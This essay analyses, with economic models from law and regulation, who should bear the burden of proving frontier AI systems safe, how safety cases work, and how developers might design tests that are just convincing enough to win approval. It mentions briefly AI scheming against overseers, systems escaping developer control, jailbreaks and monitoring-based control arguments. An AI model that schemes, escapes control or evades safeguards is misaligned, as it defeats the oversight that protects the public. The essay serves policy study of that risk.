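# What economic models predict if AI developers must prove their systems safe

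## What a proof-of-safety requirement is, and the case used to analyse it

A proof-of-safety requirement bars an AI developer from training or releasing a system until the developer shows that it is acceptably safe. Policy writers also call the idea affirmative safety. They mostly have in mind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry about large harms, like help with a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, or a system that escapes its developer's control. In *United States*, a survey of the field, the lawyer Tam reports that US bills that would require evaluations before release have yet to become law.

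Proof-of-safety requirements have long existed outside AI. For example, anyone seeking approval for a reactor design in the United States must show that it is expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

Economics is useful for analysing a proof-of-safety requirement because the requirement changes what developers do. The developer has the system, the staff and the test results, and the regulator can refuse approval. Economists have long modelled similar situations in lawsuits and the approval of new products, and their models predict what a party that must prove something will look for, disclose and withhold.

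### What the proposals would require

The bluntest version is in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a proposal from the run-up to the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It sorts AI projects by the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic. Projects below a "danger threshold" carry on as before. To start a project above it, a developer must first convince a regulator, with affirmative evidence, that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. Miotti calls this gating critical experiments. Above a second, higher threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, only a single multinational consortium may build systems.

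That second limit is low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a frontier system at the time, with 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the limit. Miotti's scheme therefore amounts to a ban on the largest models, and the proof-of-safety requirement applies only to the band of models below that limit.

Miotti's examples of proof include evidence that the company understands how its system reaches conclusions, and that jailbreaking it (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) costs more than, say, $100,000. But Miotti concedes that at present "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

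Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) came closer to a regulatory design in *Affirmative safety*. Their regulator lists categories of risk and sets a ceiling for each, and the developer must show that its activities stay below them. Their illustrative ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A developer could draw on evidence about the model's behaviour, internals and training process, and about the company itself, such as its information security and emergency plans. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough on its own. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend an affirmative safety approach,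 with thresholds that leave a margin for errors in the risk estimates.

Ceilings like these are easy to misread. Miotti takes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 0.1% goal to be a limit on the chance that a reactor raises cancer risks for its neighbours. Wasil and colleagues point out that the same agency's 0.1% figure for reactor accidents means 0.1% of certain other risks Americans already face, which is a very different quantity. But their own table gives no time period for "1 in 100,000", and 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 over a system's whole life. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is more specific, requiring the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to stay below one in ten million per year.

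The proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might write one for advanced AI. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the human reviewers and the monitoring software. It then lists the unacceptable outcomes and defends its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Next, it divides the deployment into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, individually or together. The safety case must show that the probability of a catastrophe during the deployment is below a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.1% in an example.

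Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make into four kinds, and explain them with the example of someone who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the person is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). For the fourth kind, deference, the head of the security firm gives her word that the diamond is secure, just as a developer might trust the judgement of a credible AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and to move through the other kinds in order as systems grow more capable.

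A proof that a system is safe for one stated use may not hold for another. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (an AI secretly working against its overseers) covers only deployment inside Google. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's monitoring with it, so the safety case's conclusion does not apply to the customer's use.

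Safety cases have caught on quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and both the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report use the definition from Clymer and colleagues, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics blame safety cases for a false sense of assurance. Clymer and colleagues worry that a safety case can omit an important threat without the reader noticing. They propose that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for the verifier to read alongside the safety case.

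### The opposite default

The alternative is to allow a system to be released unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Responsible scaling policies are voluntary company rules that tie safeguards to the results of dangerous-capability tests. Miotti argues that they take this approach because they presume a system is safe until an auditor finds otherwise, and that waiting for that finding is too late when the risk is extinction.

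That reading is somewhat unfair, at least to Anthropic. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that compliance might require affirmative evidence of safety, "which is generally not possible today", and that this implied a pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to produce such evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the passage and recommends a strict affirmative standard, but also accepts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

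The draft federal bill that Anthropic has since shared with members of Congress is a purer example of the opposite default. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a release, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of very large harm.

### Three choices that hide inside "the burden of proof"

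Debates about the burden of proof for AI often involve several questions at once, and someone drafting a requirement can decide each one separately.

- The burden of proof, in the sense used from here on, is the rule that says who must produce evidence and loses if none is produced.
- The approval threshold is how confident the verifier must be that a system is safe before approving it. The verifier is whoever decides whether the evidence suffices: a regulator, an auditor, or a company's own safety board.
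- The default outcome is what happens when no adequate evidence turns up: release, or no release.

In a lawsuit, the party with the burden of proof loses if it offers no evidence, so the burden also determines the default outcome. Regulation can separate the two. Buhl and colleagues describe a regime in which developers must submit safety cases but the regulator has no power to restrict deployment, so the developer does the work and can release the system regardless. In the reverse arrangement, a government laboratory would test every system, and none could be released until it finished. A statute that only puts "the burden" on developers leaves it unclear which of these arrangements it creates.

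The threshold governs something else, namely how the mistakes divide. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the point about courts, where a more stringent standard means fewer people wrongly held liable and more people wrongly let off. With AI the two mistakes are false approval, which lets an unsafe system through, and false refusal, which blocks or deters a safe one. (Kaplow's name for the threshold is the "proof burden", so the vocabulary is slippery even among specialists.)

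The threshold does not by itself settle who should carry the burden. Suppose a court will find a defendant negligent only if it is more than 50% sure. One argument for putting the burden on the plaintiff is that the defendant must win if nobody offers any evidence. That argument assumes the court would then be at even odds.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows the error with a hypothetical videotape of the event that everyone accepts as genuine. Both sides can get hold of the tape and know what is on it, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. The court knows all of this but has not seen the tape. If nobody plays it, the court should conclude that the defendant was negligent, because he would have played a tape that cleared him. This holds whether the law demands 1% certainty or 99%.

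If both sides instead expect the defendant to win when nobody plays the tape, the plaintiff will play it whenever it helps her, so an unplayed tape implies that the defendant was careful. Hay and Spier note that both patterns are equilibria (neither side gains by departing from them) even when the court simply follows its own best beliefs. The burden rule determines which of the two occurs.

The example assumes a perfect tape that costs little to play and is available to both sides, and AI evidence falls short on all three counts. A developer may stay silent because no adequate test exists, so its silence is much weaker evidence of danger. Often only the developer holds the evidence. If release is the default, that developer has no reason to disclose the evidence, whatever it shows, and the verifier learns nothing from silence. If the default is no release, the developer of a safe system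 does have a reason to come forward. Hay and Spier's rule for placing the burden depends on costs and probabilities, but what the verifier can infer from silence under each default matters too.

### A running case

Some numbers make the argument easier to follow. They are illustrative: nobody has measured them for a real frontier system.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Share of submitted systems that are safe | 70% |
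| Developer's earnings from release | $2bn |
| Total benefit to society if a released system is safe | $3bn |
| Net cost to society if a released system is unsafe | $12bn |
| Developer's cost of producing the evidence | $10m |
| Regulator's cost of producing the same evidence | $40m |

The two figures for society include the developer's $2bn, so a safe release leaves everyone else $1bn better off and an unsafe one leaves them $14bn worse off. The developer collects its $2bn either way, if we ignore lawsuits and lost reputation. Without regulation, it would gain from releasing even a system it thought had a 1% chance of being safe.

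Now take a verifier who cares about society as a whole and believes that a system is safe with probability p. In billions of dollars, release is worth

3p − 12(1 − p) = 15p − 12

on average, and refusal is worth zero. Release comes out ahead only if 15p is greater than 12, that is, if p is above 0.8. That is the approval threshold of 80%. The general formula is the harm from an unsafe release divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a safe one, here 12/15.

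Without any evidence, the verifier puts the chance that a system is safe at 70%, which is too low to approve it. Releasing every system untested would lose an expected $1.5bn per system (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 12 = −1.5). Refusing every system avoids that loss but also blocks the safe ones. A perfect test that approved only the safe 70% would be worth $2.1bn per submitted system before its own cost, and both $10m and $40m are tiny by comparison. Most of the rule's potential benefit to society therefore comes from the evidence it brings out, and a flat ban gets none of that benefit.

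Fairly weak evidence can raise the verifier's probability that a system is safe from 70% to 80%. The odds of safety are 7 to 3 at 70% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so by Bayes' rule a test result is enough if it is about 1.7 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

An 80% threshold looks lax beside the 99.9% implied by the example from Clymer and colleagues, or the 99.999% implied by the strictest ceilings in Wasil and colleagues, because the stakes differ. With the same $3bn benefit, 99.9% is the right threshold if an unsafe release costs about $3 trillion, and 99.999% is right if it costs about $300 trillion, which is more than two years of world output. A cost of $300 trillion would be absurd for a wave of fraud, but not for human extinction.

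The share of submitted systems that are safe does not affect the threshold, but it can change the default. If 90% were safe, releasing them all untested would benefit society by an average of $1.5bn per system, so a verifier with no other information should release them. The threshold would still be 80%. But if the verifier knew that silence meant no release, and that every developer of a safe system could prove its safety cheaply and conclusively, it should refuse any developer who stayed silent. As in the videotape example, the right default depends on what developers could have shown, so it cannot be determined from the threshold alone.

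### What to ask of any such rule

The calculation above takes the verifier's belief as given. In practice that belief rests on evidence which somebody with $2bn at stake may have chosen, paid for and written up. Anyone drafting or judging a proof-of-safety requirement therefore has five questions to work through, in this order:

1. Who produces the evidence, the developer or someone else, and at what cost?
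2. Which tests will that party choose, if it can choose? An uninformative test, whose result would be much the same for a safe and an unsafe system, may suit a developer very well.
3. Can the developer inflate the results, making the evidence look better without making the system any safer?
4. What will developers hold back, including safe systems that they never submit because the proof costs too much or might fail?
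5. Can the verifier actually read the evidence, well enough to tell an 80% case from a 60% one?

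## Deciding who should produce the evidence

The simple economic answer to the first of those five questions is that whichever side would spend less on the evidence, on average, should produce it. Hay and Spier derive this answer from a small model of a lawsuit. It carries over to AI if we treat the regulator as the plaintiff, the developer as the defendant, and whether the system is unsafe as the disputed fact. But it is a weaker guide than it looks, mainly because a regulator seldom knows what the evidence will show until it has paid for it.

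### What each side does under each rule

The model keeps the assumptions of the videotape example: conclusive evidence, which both sides have seen and would pay to present if that were the only way to win. Hay and Spier add that the evidence comes as a single lump, so the court sees all of it or none. (Their excuse for this is that if one side showed a misleading selection, the other would supply the rest.)

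If the burden is instead on the developer, the system is not released when neither side presents evidence. A developer with a safe system pays $10m to prove it and collects $2bn. A developer with an unsafe system presents nothing, because it would be paying $10m to prove its own system unsafe. The regulator also presents nothing. If the system is unsafe, it is blocked without any evidence, and if it is safe, the developer will prove it. Presenting nothing is the regulator's best move whatever the developer does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

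With the burden on the regulator, the roles swap:

| | System is safe | System is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on developer | Developer pays $10m to prove it; release | Nobody presents evidence; no release |
| Burden on regulator | Nobody presents evidence; release | Regulator pays $40m to prove it; no release |

All four outcomes are correct, so in this model the burden of proof affects only the cost of evidence. Each rule wastes money in one column. For example, proving that a safe system is safe costs $10m that the opposite rule would have saved. But as Gómez (2001) points out in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, a rule-maker who knew which column it was in would need no evidence. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is choose a rule according to how likely the system is to be safe.

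### The cost rule

The party with the burden pays only when it is in the right. So Hay and Spier's rule is to give the burden to the regulator if

P(unsafe) × regulator's cost < P(safe) × developer's cost

and to the developer otherwise.

In the running case, putting the burden of proof on the regulator costs an average of 0.3 × $40m = $12m per system, and putting it on the developer costs 0.7 × $10m = $7m, so the developer should carry it. If 95% of systems were safe, the figures would be $2m and $9.5m. The regulator should then carry the burden, even though its evidence costs four times as much, because it would have to produce evidence for only 5% of systems.

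The tipping point comes when the odds that the system is safe equal the ratio of the two costs of evidence. With costs of $40m and $10m, that is four to one, or an 80% chance that the system is safe. The approval threshold in the running case is also 80%, but this is a coincidence of the numbers I chose for the table. That threshold comes from the stakes, $12bn against $3bn.

The probabilities should reflect what the verifier knows before anyone presents evidence. Hay and Spier contrast a failed operation, which even careful surgeons sometimes have, with an instrument left inside the patient, which careful surgeons almost never leave. In their numerical example, 90% of people take proper care and the plaintiff's evidence costs 50% more than the defendant's. The plaintiff should keep the burden of proof unless the known facts are at least six times as likely after carelessness as after care.

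By the same arithmetic, if 95% of AI systems are safe, the burden should start with the regulator and pass to the developer once there is a warning sign at least 4.75 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. Courts already shift burdens this way. In US discrimination cases, for example, employees who show that an employer treated them differently from similar colleagues can force it to produce evidence of a legitimate reason. A compute threshold like Miotti's is a cruder trigger of the same kind, and the cost rule supports it only if systems above the threshold are unsafe much more often than systems below it.

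### Who has cheaper access to the evidence

The fourfold cost gap in the running case is an assumption, but a developer could plausibly produce the evidence for less than a regulator could. The developer already has the weights, the training records, the computing power and the staff who built the system. A regulator would have to obtain access, learn how the system works and rebuild some of the testing software.

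Courts often assign burdens to the party that has the evidence. In the US Tax Court, taxpayers must disprove the government's claim that they owe more, because they have the records of their finances. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a chapter in the US legal textbook *Understanding Evidence*, lists possession of the evidence as one of three grounds for allocating burdens, alongside policy and probabilities.

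A right to demand the developer's files would narrow the gap but not close it. Hay and Spier describe a plaintiff who has to read a file because they cannot trust the defendant's word that it is useless, and count this search as part of the cost of evidence. A regulator with access to millions of pages of training logs would have the same problem.

On some issues, though, others can produce the evidence more easily than the developer. A government weapons laboratory may be better placed to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Courts can split the burden of proof issue by issue. Someone sued over a debt has to prove that he paid it, because he can produce the receipt, while the lender has to prove most of the other facts. A proof-of-safety requirement could likewise make the developer produce evidence about training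 and safeguards and a government laboratory produce evidence about weapons.

### A regulator that has to test blind

In the model, the regulator pays $40m only for unsafe systems, because it already knows which ones they are. A real regulator usually has to test a system to find out. Hay and Spier consider this case at the end of their paper, comparing a party that already knows the evidence with a court that must investigate. The court pays whether or not it finds anything.

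In the running case, a regulator that tests every system spends $40m on each, while the developer spends an average of $7m. If 95% of systems are safe, the regulator still spends $40m on each and the developer's average rises to $9.5m. Even if every system were safe, the developer would spend only $10m. So the result that favoured the regulator at 95% holds only if the regulator somehow knows which 5% are unsafe before it pays to prove it.

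A cheap screening test could supply some of that knowledge. Suppose a $1m test flags every unsafe system and 10% of safe ones, and that 95% of systems are safe. There are three ways to organise the work:

| Arrangement | Average cost of evidence per system |
|---|---|
| Every developer of a safe system proves its safety | $9.5m |
| Regulator screens, then fully tests whatever it flags | $6.8m |
| Regulator screens, then developers must prove flagged systems safe | $1.95m |

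Screening every system and requiring proof of safety only from the developers of flagged ones saves $7.55m per system compared with requiring it from everyone, assuming the screen catches every unsafe system. Each one it misses costs society $12bn, so if 5% of systems are unsafe, the saving disappears once the screen misses more than about 1 in 80 unsafe systems. A $1m test of a frontier model is unlikely to be that reliable. Evidence costs so much less than mistakes that a rule which minimises only the cost of evidence can easily lead to the wrong arrangement.

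### Adding mistakes, doubt and bargaining

Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, extends the analysis to include mistakes. He first assumes that both sides know the truth and every case goes to court. A plaintiff will then never bring a bad claim, since she would lose. Because every claim is good, making the plaintiff prove it wastes money. The burden should fall on the defendant, who will never try to meet it.

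Applied to AI, this is an argument for putting the burden of proof on the regulator. A developer who knew that its system was unsafe and that the regulator could prove it would not apply. Developers would submit only safe systems, so the regulator would have nothing to prove and nobody would spend anything on evidence. In the running case, the 30% of submissions that are unsafe would disappear.

Hay says this can fail in practice because people may be unsure whether they are in the right, and because they may settle. Developers are unsure whether their systems are safe. In Hay's model, a party with the burden of proof produces evidence if its chance of success multiplied by the amount at stake exceeds the cost. For a developer with $2bn at stake and $10m to spend, any chance above 0.5% is enough. Nearly every developer would therefore pay for the evidence, whether or not its system was safe,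 and the average bill would be close to $10m rather than $7m.

The same calculation weakens another argument for the burden. Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argues that a demanding standard of proof screens out weak cases. A court cannot tell whether a case was worth hearing until society has paid to hear it, but plaintiffs have a good idea beforehand. If the court announces that it will award nothing unless they prove their case with enough certainty, those with weak cases will not sue. This works only if trying costs a lot compared with the prize. When trying costs $10m and the prize is $2bn, the standard deters only developers who are almost sure to fail.

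In Hay's model, a mistake happens when the party with the burden of proof is right but fails to present its evidence. The expected cost is the probability that the party is right, times the probability that it then fails to present its evidence, times the harm from ruling against it. Suppose that either party, when right, fails one time in ten. If 70% of systems are safe, putting the burden on the developer costs 0.7 × 0.1 × $3bn = $210m per system in false refusals, and putting it on the regulator costs 0.3 × 0.1 × $12bn = $360m in false approvals, so the developer should have it. If 95% are safe, the costs are $285m and $60m, and the regulator should have the burden.

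The tipping point is again 80% safe, this time because of the approval threshold. If both sides are equally likely to fail to produce evidence, the verifier learns nothing from silence, so the best default is the decision it would make on its prior belief, which depends on that threshold. Similarly, *Preponderance of Evidence* shows that in negligence cases, leaving litigation costs aside, the best assignment of the burden of proof follows from the principle behind the standard of proof.

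But the regulator is more likely than the developer to fail to prove its case when it is right. A developer with $2bn waiting will try hard to prove that a safe system is safe. An agency gains nothing comparable from blocking an unsafe one, and it may run out of money, since a $400m testing budget would cover ten systems a year. Suppose the developer fails 5% of the time and the regulator 50%. Even if 95% of systems are safe, mistakes cost an average of $142.5m per system when the developer bears the burden and $300m when the regulator does. This reverses the cost rule's answer at 95%, because evidence costs differ by only $7.5m. I find this a much better argument for putting the burden on frontier developers than the claim that their evidence is cheaper.

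Settlement adds a further problem, because the side that must produce the evidence will give something up to avoid paying for it. In Hay's example, a claim is worth 100 and evidence costs 25. A plaintiff who must prove a good claim nets 75 in court, so she will settle for anything above 75. A defendant who must disprove a bad claim will pay up to 25 to settle it. Similarly, an agency that must spend $40m to block an unsafe system might instead accept extra safeguards that do not make it safe. If the burden is on developers, one with a safe system might accept up to $10m worth of pointless conditions, which is a nuisance but does not let anything unsafe through.

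### The effect on how developers build systems

So far, the share of safe systems has been assumed to be fixed. But a proof-of-safety requirement is also supposed to make developers build safer systems, and one result in the literature seems to be evidence against this effect.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way of influencing what people do before any dispute, rather than as a search for truth. He finds that a party has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party bears the burden of proof about that behaviour. He notes that existing law mostly fits this finding. An accident victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant typically must prove that the victim was careless too. In contract cases, each side must prove the other's failure to perform. Applied to AI, the finding suggests that the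 regulator should have to prove that a system is unsafe.

Hay and Spier concluded that who bears the burden of proof does not affect how much care people take, provided their assumptions hold and the legal standard of care is sensible. Gómez uses their model to show how it can affect care. When the defendant has the burden, only defendants who took care pay the cost of proving it, which makes taking care less attractive.

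Whether it matters who bears the burden of proof depends on how much careless injurers must pay. Suppose an accident does 100 of harm and happens 10% of the time if the injurer is careless and 6% of the time if he is careful. Care costs 3 and prevents 4 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Evidence costs 20. If a careless injurer must pay for all the harm, he expects to pay 10. Being careful costs him at most 3 + 0.06 × 20 = 4.2, even if he has to produce the evidence, so he takes care whoever bears the burden.

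Gómez then considers courts that charge a careless injurer only for the harm that care would have prevented. Carelessness now costs the injurer 4. The injurer takes care if the victim has the burden of proof, because care then costs 3, but not if the injurer has the burden, because care then costs 4.2.

The same effect exists in the running case, but it is tiny. With perfect evidence and the burden on the developer, a safe system earns $1.99bn after the cost of proof and an unsafe one earns nothing, so safety is worth $1.99bn to the developer. With the burden on a regulator that always catches unsafe systems, safety is worth the full $2bn. The incentive is stronger when the regulator bears the burden, as Sanchirico's finding implies, but only by half a per cent. The difference would change a developer's decision only if making the system safe cost between $1.99bn and $2bn.

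If the regulator has the burden of proof and catches only half of unsafe systems, an unsafe system earns $1bn on average. Safety is then worth only $1bn to the developer, so it would skip a $1.2bn safety programme that it would have paid for if it had to prove the system safe. Putting the burden on the regulator gives the developer a better incentive only if the regulator catches more than 99.5% of unsafe systems.

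That comparison makes putting the burden on the developer look better than it is, because it assumes that no unsafe system passes the developer's tests. If 10% of them pass, the developer of an unsafe system will spend the $10m on the chance of passing, and safety is worth $1.8bn to it. The regulator then needs to catch only 90% of unsafe systems to create the same incentive. Incentives therefore depend mostly on how often unsafe systems get through under each arrangement, and much less on the cost of proof.

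For small products the order changes. Take an AI product that will earn $12m and needs the same $10m of evidence. With the burden on the developer, making the product safe is worth only $2m, while a regulator that catches half of unsafe products makes it worth $6m. At that detection rate, the developer's burden gives the stronger incentive only for products that earn more than $20m. This is a reason to confine a proof-of-safety requirement to large systems, or to scale the evidence to the size of the product. (It may also stop useful small products from appearing at all.)

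Evidence can improve behaviour even when developers can fake it. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a regulator that ties penalties to evidence whose cost depends on how the party behaved. Suppose convincing test results cost $10m for a safe system and $510m for an unsafe one, because the unsafe system's results must be faked. Even if both systems could win approval, the developer would spend $500m less on evidence for the safe one. A regulator that runs the tests itself removes this incentive, since the developer no longer pays the extra cost.

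Gómez also warns against the popular argument that the burden should be reversed for dangerous activities. If an activity often causes harm even when people take care, an accident is weak evidence that somebody was careless, and careful people will often have to prove their care. Both are reasons not to put the burden on the defendant. Gómez favors strict liability for dangerous activities, which makes injurers pay for the harm regardless of fault and so also discourages them from doing too much of the activity.

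His argument concerns lawsuits after an accident, whereas a proof-of-safety requirement applies before release, when there is no accident to interpret. A developer with $2bn of earnings might also be unable to pay for $14bn of harm to others. But his warning still applies to drafting an AI rule. The size of the possible harm is a reason to set a high approval threshold. The reasons to make the developer produce the evidence are that it can do so more cheaply and reliably, and that it is less likely than an agency working alone to let an unsafe system through.

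### The same choice in chemical law

Governments have tried both arrangements for chemicals. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left existing chemicals on the market. Before the Environmental Protection Agency could order a company to test one, it generally needed evidence that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. Companies had little to gain from voluntary testing, because they could already sell their products and a bad result could only hurt them. Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests in 2016.

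The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, reverses the default. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical per year may not sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. But registration does not mean the chemical has been found safe. REACH places a full burden of proof on companies only for certain chemicals of very high concern, which they may not use without permission. To get permission, they must show that they adequately control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

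A drafter of AI rules could copy this two-step structure by requiring data on many systems and proof of safety for a few. But chemicals are an imperfect guide. Chemical companies can use the same standard toxicity tests for thousands of substances, while AI developers have few standard tests. Other companies also routinely modify AI systems after release, whereas a substance does not change after its approval.

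### The maker of a general model or the firm that adapts it

Many AI products involve two companies, one that makes a general model and one that adapts it. The second company might, for example, train the model further on medical records and sell it to hospitals. Hay and Spier's rule suggests splitting the burden of proof between the two companies by issue.

Suppose 20 firms adapt the same model and all of the resulting products are safe. Evidence about the model itself, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, costs $10m. Evidence about each use, such as whether doctors catch the product's mistakes, costs $1m if the adapting firm produces it and $3m if the model's maker does, because the adapting firm knows its customers.

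| Who produces the evidence | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the 20 uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker does everything | $10m | $60m | $70m |
| Each adapting firm does everything | $200m | $20m | $220m |
| Maker covers the model, adapting firms cover their uses | $10m | $20m | $30m |

The $200m figure is based on the assumption that adapting firms can test the model as cheaply as its maker. Without the training records, they probably cannot, and some could not test it at any price. The verifier could then infer very little about the model from their silence. Small adapting firms would also face the problem described above for the $12m product.

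The split is harder to apply when adaptation changes the model. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even if the adapting firm doesn't intend it. The maker's evidence then no longer describes the model in use, and the adapting firm may not know which safeguards it has damaged. A sensible rule would require the adapting firm to show that the maker's safety case still applies after its changes, and require the maker to share the tests needed to check this. Because the maker designed the tests and can run them cheaply, sharing them would cost it little and could save each adapting firm millions.

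If the maker releases the weights for anyone to download, it may not know who is adapting the model, and some of those people will never apply for approval. A regulator can then realistically demand evidence only from the maker, and must do so before release. Safety is also harder to prove, because the maker cannot rely on monitoring or on its customers' good intentions and has to show that the model is acceptably safe even after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

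## Predicting which tests developers will choose

Putting the burden of proof on developers usually means letting them choose the tests as well. Economic theory predicts that their choice will depend on what the verifier would do without a test. If the verifier would refuse approval, a developer will pick the test most likely to win it, and such a test can have no benefit to society even when nobody lies about the results. If the verifier would approve, the developer will avoid testing.

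### A test that is just convincing enough

The first prediction comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report everything he finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

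Without an investigation, the judge never convicts, and with a perfect one she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them all, so she convicts 60% of defendants. She does this even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

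A developer that designs its own safety test is in the prosecutor's position. In the running case, 70% of submitted systems are safe and the verifier must be 80% sure. The developer's best test passes every safe system and 58% of unsafe ones. For every 1,000 systems submitted, it gives these results:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 700 | 175 | 875 |
| Fail | 0 | 125 | 125 |

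Of the 875 systems that pass, 700 are safe. That is exactly 80%, just enough for the verifier to approve them all. With a perfect test, the verifier would have approved only the 700 safe systems.

A test can raise or lower the verifier's belief that a system is safe, but averaged over all possible results, that belief must equal the 70% it started at. The developer wants the belief to reach the 80% approval threshold as often as possible, so it chooses a test that systems fail as rarely as possible and where failing proves a system unsafe. The belief then falls to zero 12.5% of the time and rises to 80% the other 87.5% (0.875 × 80% = 70%). In general, the share of systems approved is the starting probability divided by the approval threshold.

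Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of this test hold much more widely. First, a system that fails is certainly unsafe, because failing a safe one would lose the developer an approval. Second, a system that passes only just clears the threshold, because any extra confidence means the developer could have let a few more unsafe systems through. A regulator who sees many applications land just above its threshold should therefore examine who chose the tests.

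This arrangement has no net benefit for society. The safe releases are worth 0.7 × $3bn = $2.1bn per submitted system, and the unsafe ones cost 0.175 × $12bn, which is also $2.1bn. A flat ban would do as well and save the $10m spent on testing. The developer earns $1.75bn on average, and everyone else loses the same amount.

A developer can influence a test's pass rate only indirectly, by deciding how many days outside experts get to attack the system, which tools the system may use during the test, and how hard the testers try to bring out dangerous abilities. Two days of attacks might expose 42% of unsafe systems and let the other 58% pass, while two months would expose nearly all of them. The developer could report the two-day result without lying.

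In the model, the developer must commit to a test, let the verifier see its design, and report the result truthfully. Real developers have more freedom, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating, including selective silence, serves the developer better if the verifier draws the right inferences. So 87.5% is the highest approval rate the developer can get without fooling the verifier. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show that the same method of finding the best test works when more revealing tests cost more.

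### Committing to a stricter threshold

The 80% threshold came from the stakes, and it is the right rule for a verifier judging evidence that already exists. It is the wrong rule to announce to someone who is about to design the evidence. If the verifier commits to a higher threshold beforehand, the developer has to choose a more revealing test:

| Committed threshold | Unsafe systems that pass | All systems approved | Average gain to society per system |
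|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 87.5% | $0 |
| 95% | 12% | 73.7% | $1.66bn |
| 99% | 2.4% | 70.7% | $2.02bn |

Raising the standard from 80% to 95% reduces the developer's average earnings from $1.75bn to $1.47bn, before the $10m cost of the evidence, so it still has a strong incentive to apply. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that, at the extreme, a decision-maker who can commit to refusing anything short of certainty can force the interested party to run a fully revealing test.

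A verifier will find it hard to keep to the threshold it announces. Suppose it has announced 95% and a developer brings evidence that its system is 85% likely to be safe. Approval is worth 15 × 0.85 − 12 = $0.75bn on average and refusal is worth nothing, so a verifier that judges each case on its merits will approve. Developers know this and go back to designing tests for 80%. The threshold therefore has to be set in something the verifier cannot waive for a single applicant, such as a statute or a binding published standard.

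Another solution is to appoint a verifier who ignores the developer's profit. People other than the developer gain $1bn from a safe release and lose $14bn from an unsafe one, so this verifier would want to be at least 14/15, or about 93%, sure that a system was safe before approving it. Because this threshold follows from the verifier's own goals, it would need no binding commitment to keep to it. The developer's best test would then pass only one in six unsafe systems, and society, including the developer, would gain $1.5bn per submission. An agency whose mandate covers only public safety may therefore serve the economy better than one told to balance safety against industry revenue.

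#### How accurate the tests have to be

Developers can meet a 95% threshold only if a test exists that passes safe systems and catches at least 88% of unsafe ones. If the best available test misses 20% of unsafe systems, a pass gives only 92% confidence, so the threshold acts as a ban.

Checking a test's accuracy requires unsafe systems to try it on, which developers could build deliberately. If a test caught all of 23 such systems, the verifier could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 12% of systems like them. A 99.9% threshold would require nearly 1,300. The test systems also have to resemble the unsafe systems that developers would build by accident, which is hard to establish for dangers nobody has seen yet.

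Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by suggesting that the "truth" in the model can be whatever the most informative available test would reveal. "Safe" then means "would pass the best test anyone can run". The calculation still works, but the $12bn of harm comes from systems that are actually unsafe, including those that would pass that test.

#### What delay does to the argument

Evidence on a real system arrives gradually. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a company that pays for research bit by bit and stops when it has enough evidence to win approval or when success looks too unlikely. They compare three regimes loosely based on the history of US drug regulation.

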